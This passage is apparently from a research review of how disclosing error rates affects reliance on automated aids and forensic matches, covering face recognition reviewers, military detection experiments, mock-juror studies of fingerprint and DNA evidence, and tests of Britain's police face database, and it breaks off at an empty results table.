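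The second study in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* labelled an algorithm 65 percent accurate for some reviewers and 95 percent for others. This design can show whether people rely more on a system with a higher stated accuracy, but not whether giving any figure is better than giving none, because the comparison group saw neither a figure nor the algorithm's decisions. Testing that requires a group that sees the same decisions without the figure, as in some experiments with military operators.

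The accuracy figures in these experiments were also favorable to the system. A participant who reads that a system is right 95 percent of the time has a reason to follow it more. A detective who learned that only one lead in three is correct might respond quite differently, since that figure is a reason to follow the system less.

Nearly all the participants who worked with a system's verdicts were untrained, and their mistakes could not send anyone to jail. The lack of training may matter less than it seems for ordinary reviewers, since the passport staff White and colleagues tested did no better than students. It matters more for specialist examiners, who were much better at rejecting lookalikes and might judge better when to overrule a system.

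The systems also made very few errors: six per person in Hua's experiment, two in Carragher's and none in Mueller's. Estimates of how many errors people catch are therefore based on a handful of faces. Two errors in 40 pairs is still far more than a passport officer would see with a modern system and good photographs. If a long run of correct answers makes people less watchful, as Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment suggests, reviewers at work may catch a smaller share of errors than these volunteers did.

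## Do operators who are told the error rate rely on the system differently?

Most experiments that tell only some participants the error rate come from military research, where the system looks for targets instead of faces. They suggest that knowing the rate changes how readily people act on the system's output, though usually not by much. There is no sign that it helps them tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, and in some experiments people who knew the rate trusted the system more.

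### Friend or unknown

Soldiers sometimes shoot at their own side because they can't tell who is in front of them. One remedy is a device on the rifle that sends a laser signal, which a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, points out that a reply identifies the target as a friend, but if there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a broken transponder.

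In a study published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a simulated version of this aid with 24 people, who had to decide which figures on a screen to shoot. The aid's "friend" identifications were always right. Its "unknown" responses were 67 percent reliable in one condition and 80 percent in another, and in a third condition people had no aid. Half of the participants were told the aid's reliability. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), the figure they received was the share of "unknown" targets that really were enemies, called the predictive value.

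That figure should matter to a careful shooter. The odds that an "unknown" is an enemy are 2 to 1 with the weaker aid (67 percent) and 4 to 1 with the better one (80 percent). If killing a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, a shooter with the weaker aid should fire only when what she sees is at least 5 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. With the better aid, that threshold drops to 2.5 times.

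The researchers measured reliance similarly, by comparing each person's response bias with the best bias for each aid, which can reveal too much reliance as well as too little. People who knew the aid's reliability relied on the aid more appropriately than people who didn't.

When people were not told the error rate, they had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was. Bryant adds that people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but believing it was reliable was not closely related to relying on it. In a follow-up experiment, changing how the aid worked and how it showed its answer affected people's trust in it but mostly did not change how much they relied on it.

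Wang's experiment is the clearest evidence that a disclosed error rate changes behaviour, but it had only 12 people in each group. An experiment that small can reliably detect only very large differences, and the differences it does find tend to be larger than the true ones.

### A mine detector with two settings

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy people, mostly students at a Canadian university, played a naval commander searching sonar images of the seabed for mines. A simulated detector drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. Participants clicked where they thought a mine was, or on a box labelled "NO MINE".

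Everyone used the detector on two settings, with 100 images per setting, and half of the images contained a mine. The high setting produced more false alarms but missed fewer mines, so overall accuracy stayed the same. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 mine-free images | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
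| Mines missed out of 50 | 11 | 5 |
| Images the detector judged correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Alarms that would be right if one image in 100 held a mine | 6% | 4% |

Before each setting, half of the participants heard which setting it was and what false alarm rate to expect. The others had only heard that the detector was imperfect and seen examples of its mistakes. The study therefore compared a general warning with a warning that included the false alarm rate, which is close to the choice a police department faces.

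The informed group trusted the detector more. Neither group's trust differed reliably between the two settings, which is reasonable because the detector was equally accurate in both.

Knowing the number also affected response bias, measured on a scale where a lower score means a person is more willing to report a mine. The uninformed group's average fell from 1.12 on the low setting to 1.01 on the high one, so people became more willing to report mines when the detector was set to report them more readily. The informed group's average fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues suspect automation bias in the uninformed group, because mines were equally common under both settings.

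The informed group's steadier response wasn't necessarily better. On the researchers' formula, someone with no bias toward or against reporting mines would score 0. Both groups' scores showed a reluctance to report mines, and the uninformed group's shift brought it slightly closer to neutral. That may have been an improvement, because half the images contained a mine.

Knowing the error rate did not significantly improve people's ability to tell images with mines from images without them. The detector didn't help much either. After some practice, people were right on 84 percent of images when working alone, 81 percent with the detector on its low setting, and 82 percent with it on its high setting.

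The wording of the disclosure was also loose. Participants heard that the detector would raise a false alarm on 12 or 24 percent of "the trials", but those were percentages of mine-free images, so the true share of all trials was half as large. Anyone who took the script literally would have thought the detector worse than it was, yet the informed group still trusted it more. (As printed, the script also says that the high setting may detect fewer mines, when in fact it detected more. That may be a slip in the published version. If the experimenters read it out that way, it could help explain why the informed group didn't become readier to report mines.)

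### Why admitting errors can raise trust

An earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) also found that people thought better of an aid after learning how many mistakes it had made. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 pictures, with advice from either a machine or a person. Half of them then learned the adviser's total number of errors. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports that those participants rated both kinds of adviser more favourably than those who weren't told the total.

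One explanation is that people who aren't told the error rate assume it is higher than it is. A participant in the mine experiment got no feedback on the real task, so she had to judge the detector mainly by how often it disagreed with her. She was right on about 84 percent of images and the detector on 83 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 28 percent of images. An uninformed participant might attribute most of those disagreements to the detector's mistakes, while an informed one knew the error rate, which limited how many she could attribute to it.

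Knowing why a system makes errors may affect how people rely on it, as may knowing how often it makes them. In a 2003 paper, Dzindolet and colleagues reported that people at first trusted an automated aid, then came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. People who had heard why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Informed participants in the mine experiment also heard a reason for the errors, which was that their commander had chosen the detector's setting and that this affected how many mines it found. Their extra trust may have come from the reason, the error rate or both.

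A disclosed error rate can raise or lower trust, depending on what the person would otherwise have believed. A student who half expects a sonar detector to be useless may find a 24 percent error rate reassuring. A detective who thinks a face match is almost certainly right should be alarmed to learn that two in three leads are wrong. An organisation that discloses a rate to make reviewers more careful needs to know what they already believe, since the same number could make some of them less careful.

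### What people learn from using the system

People who use a system for long enough can form their own estimate of its accuracy, which can replace the stated one. In a 2019 experiment, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked members of the public to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a machine learning model, and told different groups different accuracy figures for it. People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but the figure had less influence after they had seen how well the model did in practice.

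In a 2016 experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, participants ran a simulated warehouse with advice from an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. Some read an accurate statement of its reliability, while others read one that overstated or understated it. Schuler reports that people followed the aid more and more over two or four days, and that the statement they had read did not affect how much they followed it.

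Schuler then ran his own test of disclosure. His 78 participants, all university students, kept a swarm of simulated drones on course while watching for threats in the drones' photographs. A detector raised an alarm for possible threats. Participants could report the threat at once or switch screens to check the photographs, but checking lost them points for steering. The detector was right 67 percent of the time when it raised an alarm and 75 percent of the time when it didn't. Schuler told two groups these rates, one as percentages and the other as frequencies, and didn't tell a third group of 26.

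| | No figures | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms reported without checking, first quarter | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Alarms reported without checking, last quarter | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| Alarms checked, first quarter | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Alarms checked, last quarter | 43% | 40% | 40% |

Telling people the error rate made almost no difference to how they handled alarms, and total scores didn't differ significantly between groups. The informed groups dismissed slightly more alarms without looking, roughly 4 to 6 percent compared with 2 percent in the uninformed group. Schuler also thinks the informed groups settled into their habits sooner, since their behaviour had levelled off by the third quarter while the uninformed group's was still changing, but he says this needs more research.

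These results don't rule out a useful effect. In the last quarter, the share of alarms reported without checking was 2 percentage points higher in the group given percentages than in the group given no figures, but the published margins of error allow for a true difference of about 20 points in either direction. The uninformed group also came from one of Schuler's earlier experiments, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Schuler also acknowledges that a predictive value of 67 percent gives people little guidance on whether to check.

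The biggest difference from the mine experiment is that Schuler's participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. The uninformed group could work out the detector's accuracy from experience, and after about 50 trials it knew much of what the informed group had been told at the start. Disclosure should matter more when operators don't find out whether they were right.

Experience is a poor guide to rare errors, even when operators always find out whether an answer was right. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance that its first 20 answers will all be correct. At 99.9 percent, the chance of seeing no error in 1,000 answers is about the same. Someone who relied on experience alone would often conclude that such a system never fails.

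People also learn unevenly from experience. In a 2022 study by Hutchinson and colleagues, summarised by Schuler, participants classified vessels with an aid whose reliability changed partway through. They were slow to use it more when it improved, and cut back more sharply when it got worse. People's estimates of reliability can fail to rise and fall with the true rate, or can be too high or too low overall. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both problems, varying how much people use an aid and how noticeable its errors are.

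When people notice that one system is better than another, their opinion may change more than their behaviour. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes* (Short, 2026), two groups of 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of snow. They trusted and followed an automated forecast more when it was 90 percent reliable than when it was 70 percent reliable, but they tended to follow the better forecast less than they should have. Short also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised use.

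A description without numbers can also influence people, particularly when they can't see well enough to judge for themselves. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 students the same target detector under two descriptions. One group read that it was highly advanced and had superior test scores, and the other read that it was obsolete and had inferior scores. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. With poor images, when the detector put the chance of a target at 50 percent, students with the "advanced" detector reported a target on about 16 of 24 trials, compared with 13 for the others. The "advanced" group also raised more false alarms. Face searches often start with poor images, so a vendor's reputation might have a similar effect on detectives.

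### Alarms that are usually false

The opposite danger is that people hear so many false alarms that they start to ignore the true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. It depends heavily on predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Half of the images in the mine experiment contained a mine, so most alarms were correct. On a real stretch of seabed, perhaps one image in 100 would contain a mine, and at least 94 percent of the same detector's alarms would be false on either setting.

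Schuler combined results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing something else. When the share of correct alarms rose by 10 percentage points, people acted on about 7 percent more of the alarms without checking and checked about 5 percent fewer. When fewer than about 70 percent of alarms were correct, people checked more often than they acted without checking. The estimate for checking is shaky because it comes from only three of the studies.

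How people respond to an unreliable alarm also depends on whether they can check it. In 2014 Manzey and colleagues published four experiments set in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were right anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the time. When people could not check the alarms, most either acted on at least nine in ten or ignored at least nine in ten. Only people whose alarms were right half the time or less ignored that many. When people could check, these all-or-nothing responses largely disappeared, except with the least reliable alarms.

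Ignoring every alarm is the best policy when only 30 percent of alarms are right, nobody can check them, and acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one. People often instead act on alarms about as often as the alarms are right. If an alarm is right 70 percent of the time, someone who acts on a random 70 percent of alarms chooses correctly only 58 percent of the time, while someone who acts on all of them is correct 70 percent of the time.

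The two kinds of error usually aren't equally harmful, however. Du and colleagues describe an airport scanner that detects 95 percent of threats and clears 95 percent of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16 percent of its alarms are correct. They conclude that, leaving aside the harm from missing a threat, an officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But the officer can't know which 16 until someone has opened them all. If a missed threat could kill people, she should open every bag that sets off the alarm, and the low predictive value is mainly a reason to stay calm while she does it.

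The example also shows how easily people can misunderstand a disclosed rate. An officer who hears that the scanner is "95 percent accurate" may think that an alarm means a 95 percent chance of a threat. Calculating the actual chance requires Bayes' rule, which most people find hard to apply.

Du and colleagues tested whether the kind of rate matters, giving 60 students the same drone task that Schuler used. One group learned the detector's overall accuracy, another its predictive values, and a third its hit rate and correct rejection rate, which are the shares of real threats and of harmless scenes that it classified correctly. When the less accurate of two detectors gave no alarm, it was right 92 percent of the time. Students told the predictive values accepted the lack of an alarm without checking 84 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those told the overall accuracy and 38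 percent for those told the hit and correct rejection rates. The third group also scored worst overall, because needless checking kept them from steering.

The groups did not differ significantly in how they treated alarms or how accurately they found threats. Every group was given figures, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure helped. It does suggest that the wrong kind of figure can be nearly useless. This is a concern for face recognition because the false match rate that testers publish has the same weakness as a correct rejection rate. It leaves out how likely the right person is to be in the database.

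In the million-person search worked out earlier, two in three candidates were wrong, and at that rate some people in Manzey's experiments might have ignored every alarm. Detectives may not develop that distrust, because they usually see one lead at a time and may never find out that it was wrong. Disclosing the predictive value could have the same effect on them as repeated false alarms have on other operators. If Manzey's results apply, detectives with time and evidence to check would then check more, while those without would either drop the leads or carry on as before.

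### How far this applies to operators at work

In all three experiments that compared informed and uninformed people, most of the system's alerts were correct. The predictive values were 67 and 80 percent in Wang's experiment, 79 and 87 percent in Knocton's, and 67 percent in Schuler's. None of the three shows what people do when they learn that most of a system's alerts are wrong, which is what people checking many face searches would need to be told.

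The participants were also mostly beginners. Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to spot a detector's mistakes more quickly. Trained operators might need an error rate less because they can judge each alert themselves, or they might use it better because they can tell which alerts to doubt. Passport staff did no better than students at finding faces, so job experience doesn't guarantee either advantage.

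The stakes were small as well. Knocton's participants received course credit and competed for a bonus of 10 Canadian dollars, and nobody in the drone task could be hurt. People who face an inquiry after shooting someone on their own side or arresting the wrong man may take a known error rate more seriously. They may also have more reason to follow the system, if doing so is easier to defend afterwards.

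The delay between learning the error rate and making a decision could matter even more. Knocton's participants heard the rate just before using the detector, and Du's had it on screen throughout. An officer might hear it once in a training session and make a decision months later. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show whether the rate would still affect that decision.

A disclosed error rate probably influences people more outside the laboratory, where they lack feedback. Participants in Schuler's and Yin's experiments could compare the figure with what they saw. A detective whose leads mostly go unresolved can't do that, so an official figure might shape his view of the software for years. That would be useful if the figure were right, but if it came from tests on much better images than his, he would trust the software too much and have no way of finding out.

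## What do jurors do with the error rate of a forensic match?

Jurors who hear that a fingerprint or DNA profile matches the defendant are in much the same position as a detective with a face match. They can't repeat the comparison, so they have to decide how much to trust someone else's. They also usually don't learn whether the match was right.

In other ways jurors are better placed than people who check AI identifications. Nobody rushes them, a defence lawyer has an incentive to tell them how the match could be wrong, and the match comes from a human expert whom both sides can question. Their decision also differs because they must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict, so a small loss of confidence in a match could change a verdict.

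Most of the evidence comes from mock jurors, who read or watch an invented case and say how they would vote. When they learn that a fingerprint match could be wrong, they usually give it less weight. They respond less consistently to warnings about other kinds of evidence, and they have trouble combining an error rate with a second number.

### An examiner who admits the match could be wrong

In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett and Mitchell (2013) first asked 1,252 people, mostly from the United States and India, to read about a masked man who robbed a shop. One group read nothing about fingerprints, and the rest read one of 15 versions of an examiner's testimony. Participants then rated how likely the defendant was to be the robber from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even chance.

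The average rating was 3.16 without a fingerprint and 4.38 when the examiner simply reported a match. Stronger language, such as calling it a "practical impossibility" that the print came from someone else, raised the rating only to 4.45, not a significant increase. But when the examiner added that the print could have come from someone else, the rating fell to 3.50, not significantly higher than without a fingerprint.

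Some participants pointed out that the defendant might have left the print as a customer, so a second experiment, with 689 Americans, put the print on the robber's gun. The examiner told some participants that he had never made a mistake and that the chance of another source was "infinitesimal". He told others that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the defendant might not be the source. The average rating was 5.41 in the first group and 4.91 in the second, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Since the rating without a fingerprint was 3.30, the admission of possible error removed about a quarter of the fingerprint's effect. The average estimated probability that the defendant had left the print fell from 76 to 68 percent.

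Every examiner in this second experiment either admitted or dismissed the risk of error, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the admission and how much from the dismissal.

Garrett and Mitchell also report that the admission did less damage when the examiner had described his method. The table averages their published results.

| Average rating that the defendant was the robber | Method not described | Method described |
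|---|---|---|
| Examiner dismissed the risk of error | 5.45 | 5.38 |
| Examiner admitted the risk of error | 4.78 | 5.05 |

The description halved the drop, from 0.67 to 0.33. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the result is plausible but needs repeating. According to the description, fingerprints are permanent, no two people share them, and a second examiner checks each match. The description did not include how often examiners are wrong, so if it does reassure jurors, it does so without evidence of accuracy.

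Giving a match less weight can make jurors less accurate. In the first experiment, people who heard a plain match put the probability that the defendant had left the print at only 63 percent. Thompson's model of examiners' accuracy, described earlier, gives an identification a likelihood ratio of about 500. A juror who put the probability at 10 percent before hearing about the print should therefore have raised it to about 98 percent. If this examiner was as good as those in the accuracy tests, the admission moved jurors further from the right answer.

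### The examiner's score and the method's error rate

The examiner's admission was a general warning, since he gave no number. Later studies gave jurors numbers or test results.

Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, presented a case to a nationally representative sample of American adults (more than 1,400 people, according to the University of Virginia School of Law). Some were told the examiner's result on a proficiency test, in which examiners compare prints whose true source the testers know. Participants gave less weight to examiners with worse results. Those told nothing about proficiency gave the match about as much weight as those told that the examiner was highly proficient.

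Participants responded the same way whether the examiner's mistakes on the test were false matches or missed matches, though this should have made a large difference. Suppose one examiner misses 10 percent of true matches and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of prints from different fingers, and another has the two rates reversed. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of pair, they make the same number of mistakes. But a match declared by the first examiner multiplies the odds that the prints came from the same finger by 900, while one declared by the second multiplies them by only 10. A single accuracy score doesn't show this difference, and the study suggests that jurors may not use the information even when they have it.

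Jurors also disagree about whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. The largest group in the survey thought the two errors were equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought the wrongful acquittal was worse. These views predicted how people weighed the evidence, so two jurors who understand an error rate equally well may still vote differently.

*Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports two studies of about 1,400 people each. Participants read a trial transcript in which the main evidence was a fingerprint or a bite mark. Some learned the examiner's results on blind tests, which examiners take without knowing they are being tested. Participants voted to convict less often when the examiner had made six mistakes in the past year than when the examiner had made none, claimed to be highly proficient without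 proof, or didn't discuss proficiency. Even so, 65 percent of those who read the error-prone examiner's testimony voted to convict in the first study, and 71 percent did in the second.

Compared with saying nothing about proficiency, telling jurors that the examiner had a perfect proficiency record did not increase convictions in the first study. It did in the second study, where it also helped the examiner withstand cross-examination. Crozier and colleagues warn that laboratories could gain an advantage by disclosing only good scores.

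The scores changed participants' opinions of the examiner but not of fingerprint or bite mark comparison, which is reasonable because each score describes one person. Scores that differ between examiners can also lead jurors to doubt the matches most likely to be wrong, which a single error rate for a whole method cannot do.

In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) tested whether disclosing the method's error rate affects verdicts. They had 897 people read about a shop robbery in which the only link to the defendant was a fingerprint or a voice recording. The expert either declared a match outright or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions either included error rates or were generic. The error rates reduced guilty votes only when the expert had declared an outright fingerprint match.

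Jurors were already much more sceptical of voice comparison than of fingerprints. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with a fingerprint. Jurors who heard the voice evidence may therefore not have needed an error rate to doubt it. Garrett and colleagues conclude that error rates matter most for evidence that people already assume is highly reliable.

It is harder to explain why the error rate had no effect when jurors also heard a likelihood ratio. They may have already learned from the ratio that the match was uncertain, or they may have found two sets of numbers too many to take in. But a likelihood ratio that measures only how closely two prints resemble each other doesn't account for the examiner's mistakes, so jurors who hear one still need the error rate.

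### Why some jurors ignored the limitations

Two earlier experiments, both summarised by Garrett and Mitchell, gave less reason to expect that disclosure would work. In 2009, McQuiston-Surrett and Saks told mock jurors about the limitations of hair comparison, either through cross-examination or through the judge's instructions. Neither method changed the jurors' estimates of how likely it was that the hair was the defendant's. In 2011, Koehler found that a shoeprint expert was less persuasive when he admitted a risk of error under questioning by the prosecution, but that the risk had no effect when it emerged in cross-examination.

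Garrett and Mitchell found no such difference. Their examiner's admission worked at least as well in cross-examination, where the average rating was about 4.8, as under questioning by the prosecution, where it was about 5.1. They suggest that the effect of cross-examination depends on what jurors already believe and on what the witness has claimed. In their two experiments, 93 and 94 percent of participants believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique. That belief can easily lead people to think that examiners can't confuse two people's prints, though a smudged partial print can mislead an examiner even if no two fingers are alike. An admission of error would be news to someone who thinks this, whereas people may never have thought that hair or shoeprints were so reliable.

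The results for voices and fingerprints support this explanation, because they come from a single experiment that used the same crime and instructions for both. But the explanation can't account for everything, because Koehler's jurors presumably had the same beliefs about shoeprints whichever lawyer asked the questions. They may have taken an admission to the prosecution as a sign of honesty, and criticism from the defence as a lawyer doing her job.

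Jurors' responses may also depend on whether the witness admits doubt about the particular match or only about the method in general. Garrett and Mitchell's examiner conceded that the defendant might not be the source of the print. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks described the limitations of a method, which a juror can accept while still thinking that the expert was right this time. Participants in the face-matching experiments may have done something similar when they overruled a system they believed was right 95 percent of the time.

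Jurors can also trust a method too strongly for a warning to change their minds. *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence* (Reiser, 2015) cites a survey in which 64 percent of mock jurors ranked DNA as the most reliable of five kinds of evidence. Yet error rates have had mixed effects on how jurors treat DNA evidence, which suggests that they don't always have more effect on evidence that jurors trust more.

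### One in a billion and one in a thousand

A jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child in 1991, although eleven alibi witnesses testified for him and bank records placed him in another state. The main evidence against him was a tentative identification and a DNA match. Reiser writes that more than three years after the conviction, a new test showed that his DNA did not match, and he was released.

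Two things can produce a false DNA match. One is coincidence, when two people share the part of the profile that the laboratory examined. Experts give the chance of this as a random match probability (RMP), which is often one in billions or less. The other is a laboratory error (E), such as a mislabelled or contaminated sample. If the two are independent, the chance that the laboratory reports a match for someone who isn't the source is

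1 − (1 − RMP)(1 − E),

which is close to RMP + E when both are small. If the random match probability is one in a billion and the laboratory error rate is one in a thousand, the total is 0.001000001. The rarity of the profile hardly matters, because the laboratory is a million times more likely to make a mistake than to find a coincidental match.

The table shows how likely a reported match makes it that the defendant was the source, assuming the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand and the laboratory never misses a true match.

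| Random match probability | Laboratory error rate | The match multiplies the odds by | Chance the defendant is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | Zero | 1 billion | 99.9999% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

Cutting the laboratory's false positive rate to a tenth raises the chance that a match is right from 50 to 91 percent, but making the profile a thousand times rarer doesn't change it. As with face searches, many matches can be wrong even when the error rate is low; in the second row, half are. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, warn that ignoring false positives is especially dangerous when police found the suspect by searching a database, because there may be little other evidence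 against him, as with a face search.

Courts have usually heard only the smaller number. Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, argued that they should hear both, because the evidence is a laboratory's report of a match and not the match itself. In proficiency tests between 1988 and 1994, laboratories reported false matches in between one in several hundred and one in several thousand comparisons. (Those figures are too old to describe laboratories today.)

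A National Research Council report published that year took the opposite view. It said that experts should not combine error rates with match probabilities, because nobody could reliably measure the chance of error in a particular case. The prosecution's statistician in the O. J. Simpson trial also said that error rates were irrelevant to casework.

Koehler replied that every laboratory can find reasons to think its own work is better than average. Even a laboratory that passes ten tests without a mistake could have an error rate as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 100 tests without a mistake, the upper limit is still 3 percent.

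The council was right that an average error rate doesn't fit every case. If a second laboratory tests a separate part of the sample and also finds a match, the chance that both made a mistake is much smaller, though a second test can't correct a mistake made before the sample was divided, such as a wrong label. But leaving the error rate out of the calculation treats it as zero, which is a worse estimate than the average.

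### Whether jurors see which number matters

Jurors do respond to the laboratory error rate in some conditions. In a 1995 experiment by Koehler, Chia and Lindsey, the random match probability was one in a billion and the laboratory error rate was 2 percent or 0.1 percent. According to *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007), people who heard only the random match probability convicted twice as often as people who received a laboratory error rate or a figure that combined the two.

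Jurors do worse when they have to combine the chances of a coincidental match and a laboratory error themselves. Schklar and Diamond (1999), in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, gave 219 students one of seven versions of an expert's testimony in a sexual assault case. Some versions put the chance of a coincidental match at 2 percent and the chance of a laboratory error at one in a billion, and others swapped the two figures. The combined chance of a false match is about 2 percent either way. The students combined separate figures incorrectly, and they generally gave the match less weight than they should have under Bayes' rule.

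A juror might hear that the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion and that the lab's error rate is one in a thousand, then settle on a figure in between, such as one in a million. She would be overstating the strength of the match a thousandfold. An expert could prevent this by combining the two figures for her.

The students' own beliefs about laboratory mistakes and tampering also affected their judgments. It can be rational to consider these possibilities. Koehler points out that if a juror thinks there is a 20 percent chance that police planted the blood, a DNA match can multiply the odds that the defendant was at the scene by at most five, however rare the profile.

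Reiser gave 204 Americans a case about a theft from an office safe. All of them read that the defendant's DNA matched and that the chance of a coincidence was one in 100 million. Half also read that the laboratory declared a false match in about one test in 100. This error rate should have cut the likelihood ratio from 100 million to about 100, but disclosing it had no significant effect on verdicts or estimates of guilt. The other evidence, such as an alibi and an eyewitness, had a far greater effect.

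The experiment had about 50 people for each version of the case, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Reiser also couldn't tell whether participants misunderstood the error rate or understood it and decided that no error had happened in this case. When the other evidence against a defendant is strong, even a likelihood ratio of 100 may be enough to convict him, so an unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake.

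Disclosing an error rate can help the prosecution. Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, ran a large study with people from an Illinois jury pool. The random match probability was one in 40,000, and some participants also heard that the laboratory's false positive rate was one in 1,000. Where hearing the false positive rate had a noticeable effect, it made people more willing to convict. They may have previously assumed that laboratories make mistakes more often than that. Similarly, participants in the mine-detection experiment trusted the detector more once they knew its false alarm rate.

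Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about jurors. People from a county jury pool considered a DNA match with a random match probability of one in a trillion, and their judgments were generally consistent with Bayes' rule. However, they gave the match too much weight when the chance of a laboratory error was high, which is when they most needed to use the error rate.

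*Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015), an experiment with 541 people, also found that the kind of evidence mattered. People's verdicts reflected the strength of a DNA match however the expert expressed it, but they reflected the strength of a shoeprint match only when the expert gave a random match probability. People also gave the shoeprint less weight than their own estimates of the chance of error would justify.

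The wording of a match statistic can affect jurors more than its size. Koehler gave 256 mock jurors a rape case with a DNA match. When the expert said that about one person in 100, or one in 1,000, would have the profile, 21 percent voted guilty. When the expert described equally strong evidence by saying that the match was 100, or 1,000, times more likely if the defendant was the source, 35 percent did. Changing the number from 100 to 1,000 had no significant effect, although it made the evidence ten times stronger.

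The first statement may help the defence more because it reminds jurors that other people would match too. A detective might likewise learn more from "this search would return about one innocent person" than from "the false match rate is one in a million".

### An expert for the other side

Kaye and colleagues tested what happens when an opposing expert explains the numbers. They showed a 70-minute filmed trial to 480 people reporting for jury duty at a Delaware courthouse, and had them deliberate in groups of eight. The evidence was mitochondrial DNA, a less distinctive kind of DNA, from hairs in a bank robber's sweatshirt. An FBI analyst testified that it excluded 99.98 percent of white men, and agreed under cross-examination that about six men in the area would match. A defence expert said that the FBI had left out near matches and that the true number was about 57.

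Most jurors accepted her criticism. Many also seemed to agree with the defence lawyer that a match shared by dozens of men was worthless, which was a mistake. Even by the defence expert's figures, only about one white man in 500 would match, so the match multiplied the odds that the hairs were the defendant's by about 500. A smaller number made the opposite mistake and treated the 99.98 percent as the chance that the hairs were his. The statistics did not overwhelm the jurors, but an opposing side can lead jurors to give a match too little weight as well as too much.

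In a 2021 study, Mitchell and Garrett tested how defence experts in a fingerprint case affected 1,716 adults. The results come from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics.

| What the defence expert said | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No defence expert | 76% |
| Fingerprint comparison carries a general risk of error | 58% |
| This print was not suitable for comparison | 38% |
| This print did not come from the defendant | 32% |

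An expert's general explanation reduced convictions by 18 percentage points, while testimony from an expert who had examined the print reduced them by 38 or 44 points. The difference makes sense because testimony about the print gave jurors a reason to doubt that particular print, not just fingerprints in general.

The comparisons CSAFE describes show that people who start out trusting fingerprints will change their verdicts when an expert explains in detail how a match can be wrong. The comparisons are between different experts and no expert, so they don't establish Mitchell's view that a defence expert can teach jurors more about error than cross-examination can. Police reviewers rarely hear from such an expert, because the suspect usually doesn't even have a lawyer when the reviewers decide whether to act on a face match.

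## How do organisations respond when they learn their system's error rate?

A reviewer at work has less freedom than a juror to decide how much a match is worth, because her employer usually sets the threshold, the time she has for each match and what happens after she says "same".

The threshold determines which candidates the reviewer sees. If it is low, the reviewer has to reject more wrong candidates, but raising it hides any true match that scores below it.

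A reviewer who has to clear 200 leads in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she learns that one lead in ten is wrong, she can't look much longer at any of them. She can only reject leads more readily, which means she also discards true matches.

An organisation's rules for acting on a match determine what a reviewer's doubt can change. If police need evidence unrelated to appearance before they arrest anyone, a mistaken match may only waste some detective work. If the organisation treats the match as final, knowing the error rate doesn't help the reviewer at all.

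### The tests of Britain's police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the algorithm. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) gives the results.

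The laboratory used good photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 it didn't, and any of these searches that returned somebody above the threshold counted as a false positive.

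| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
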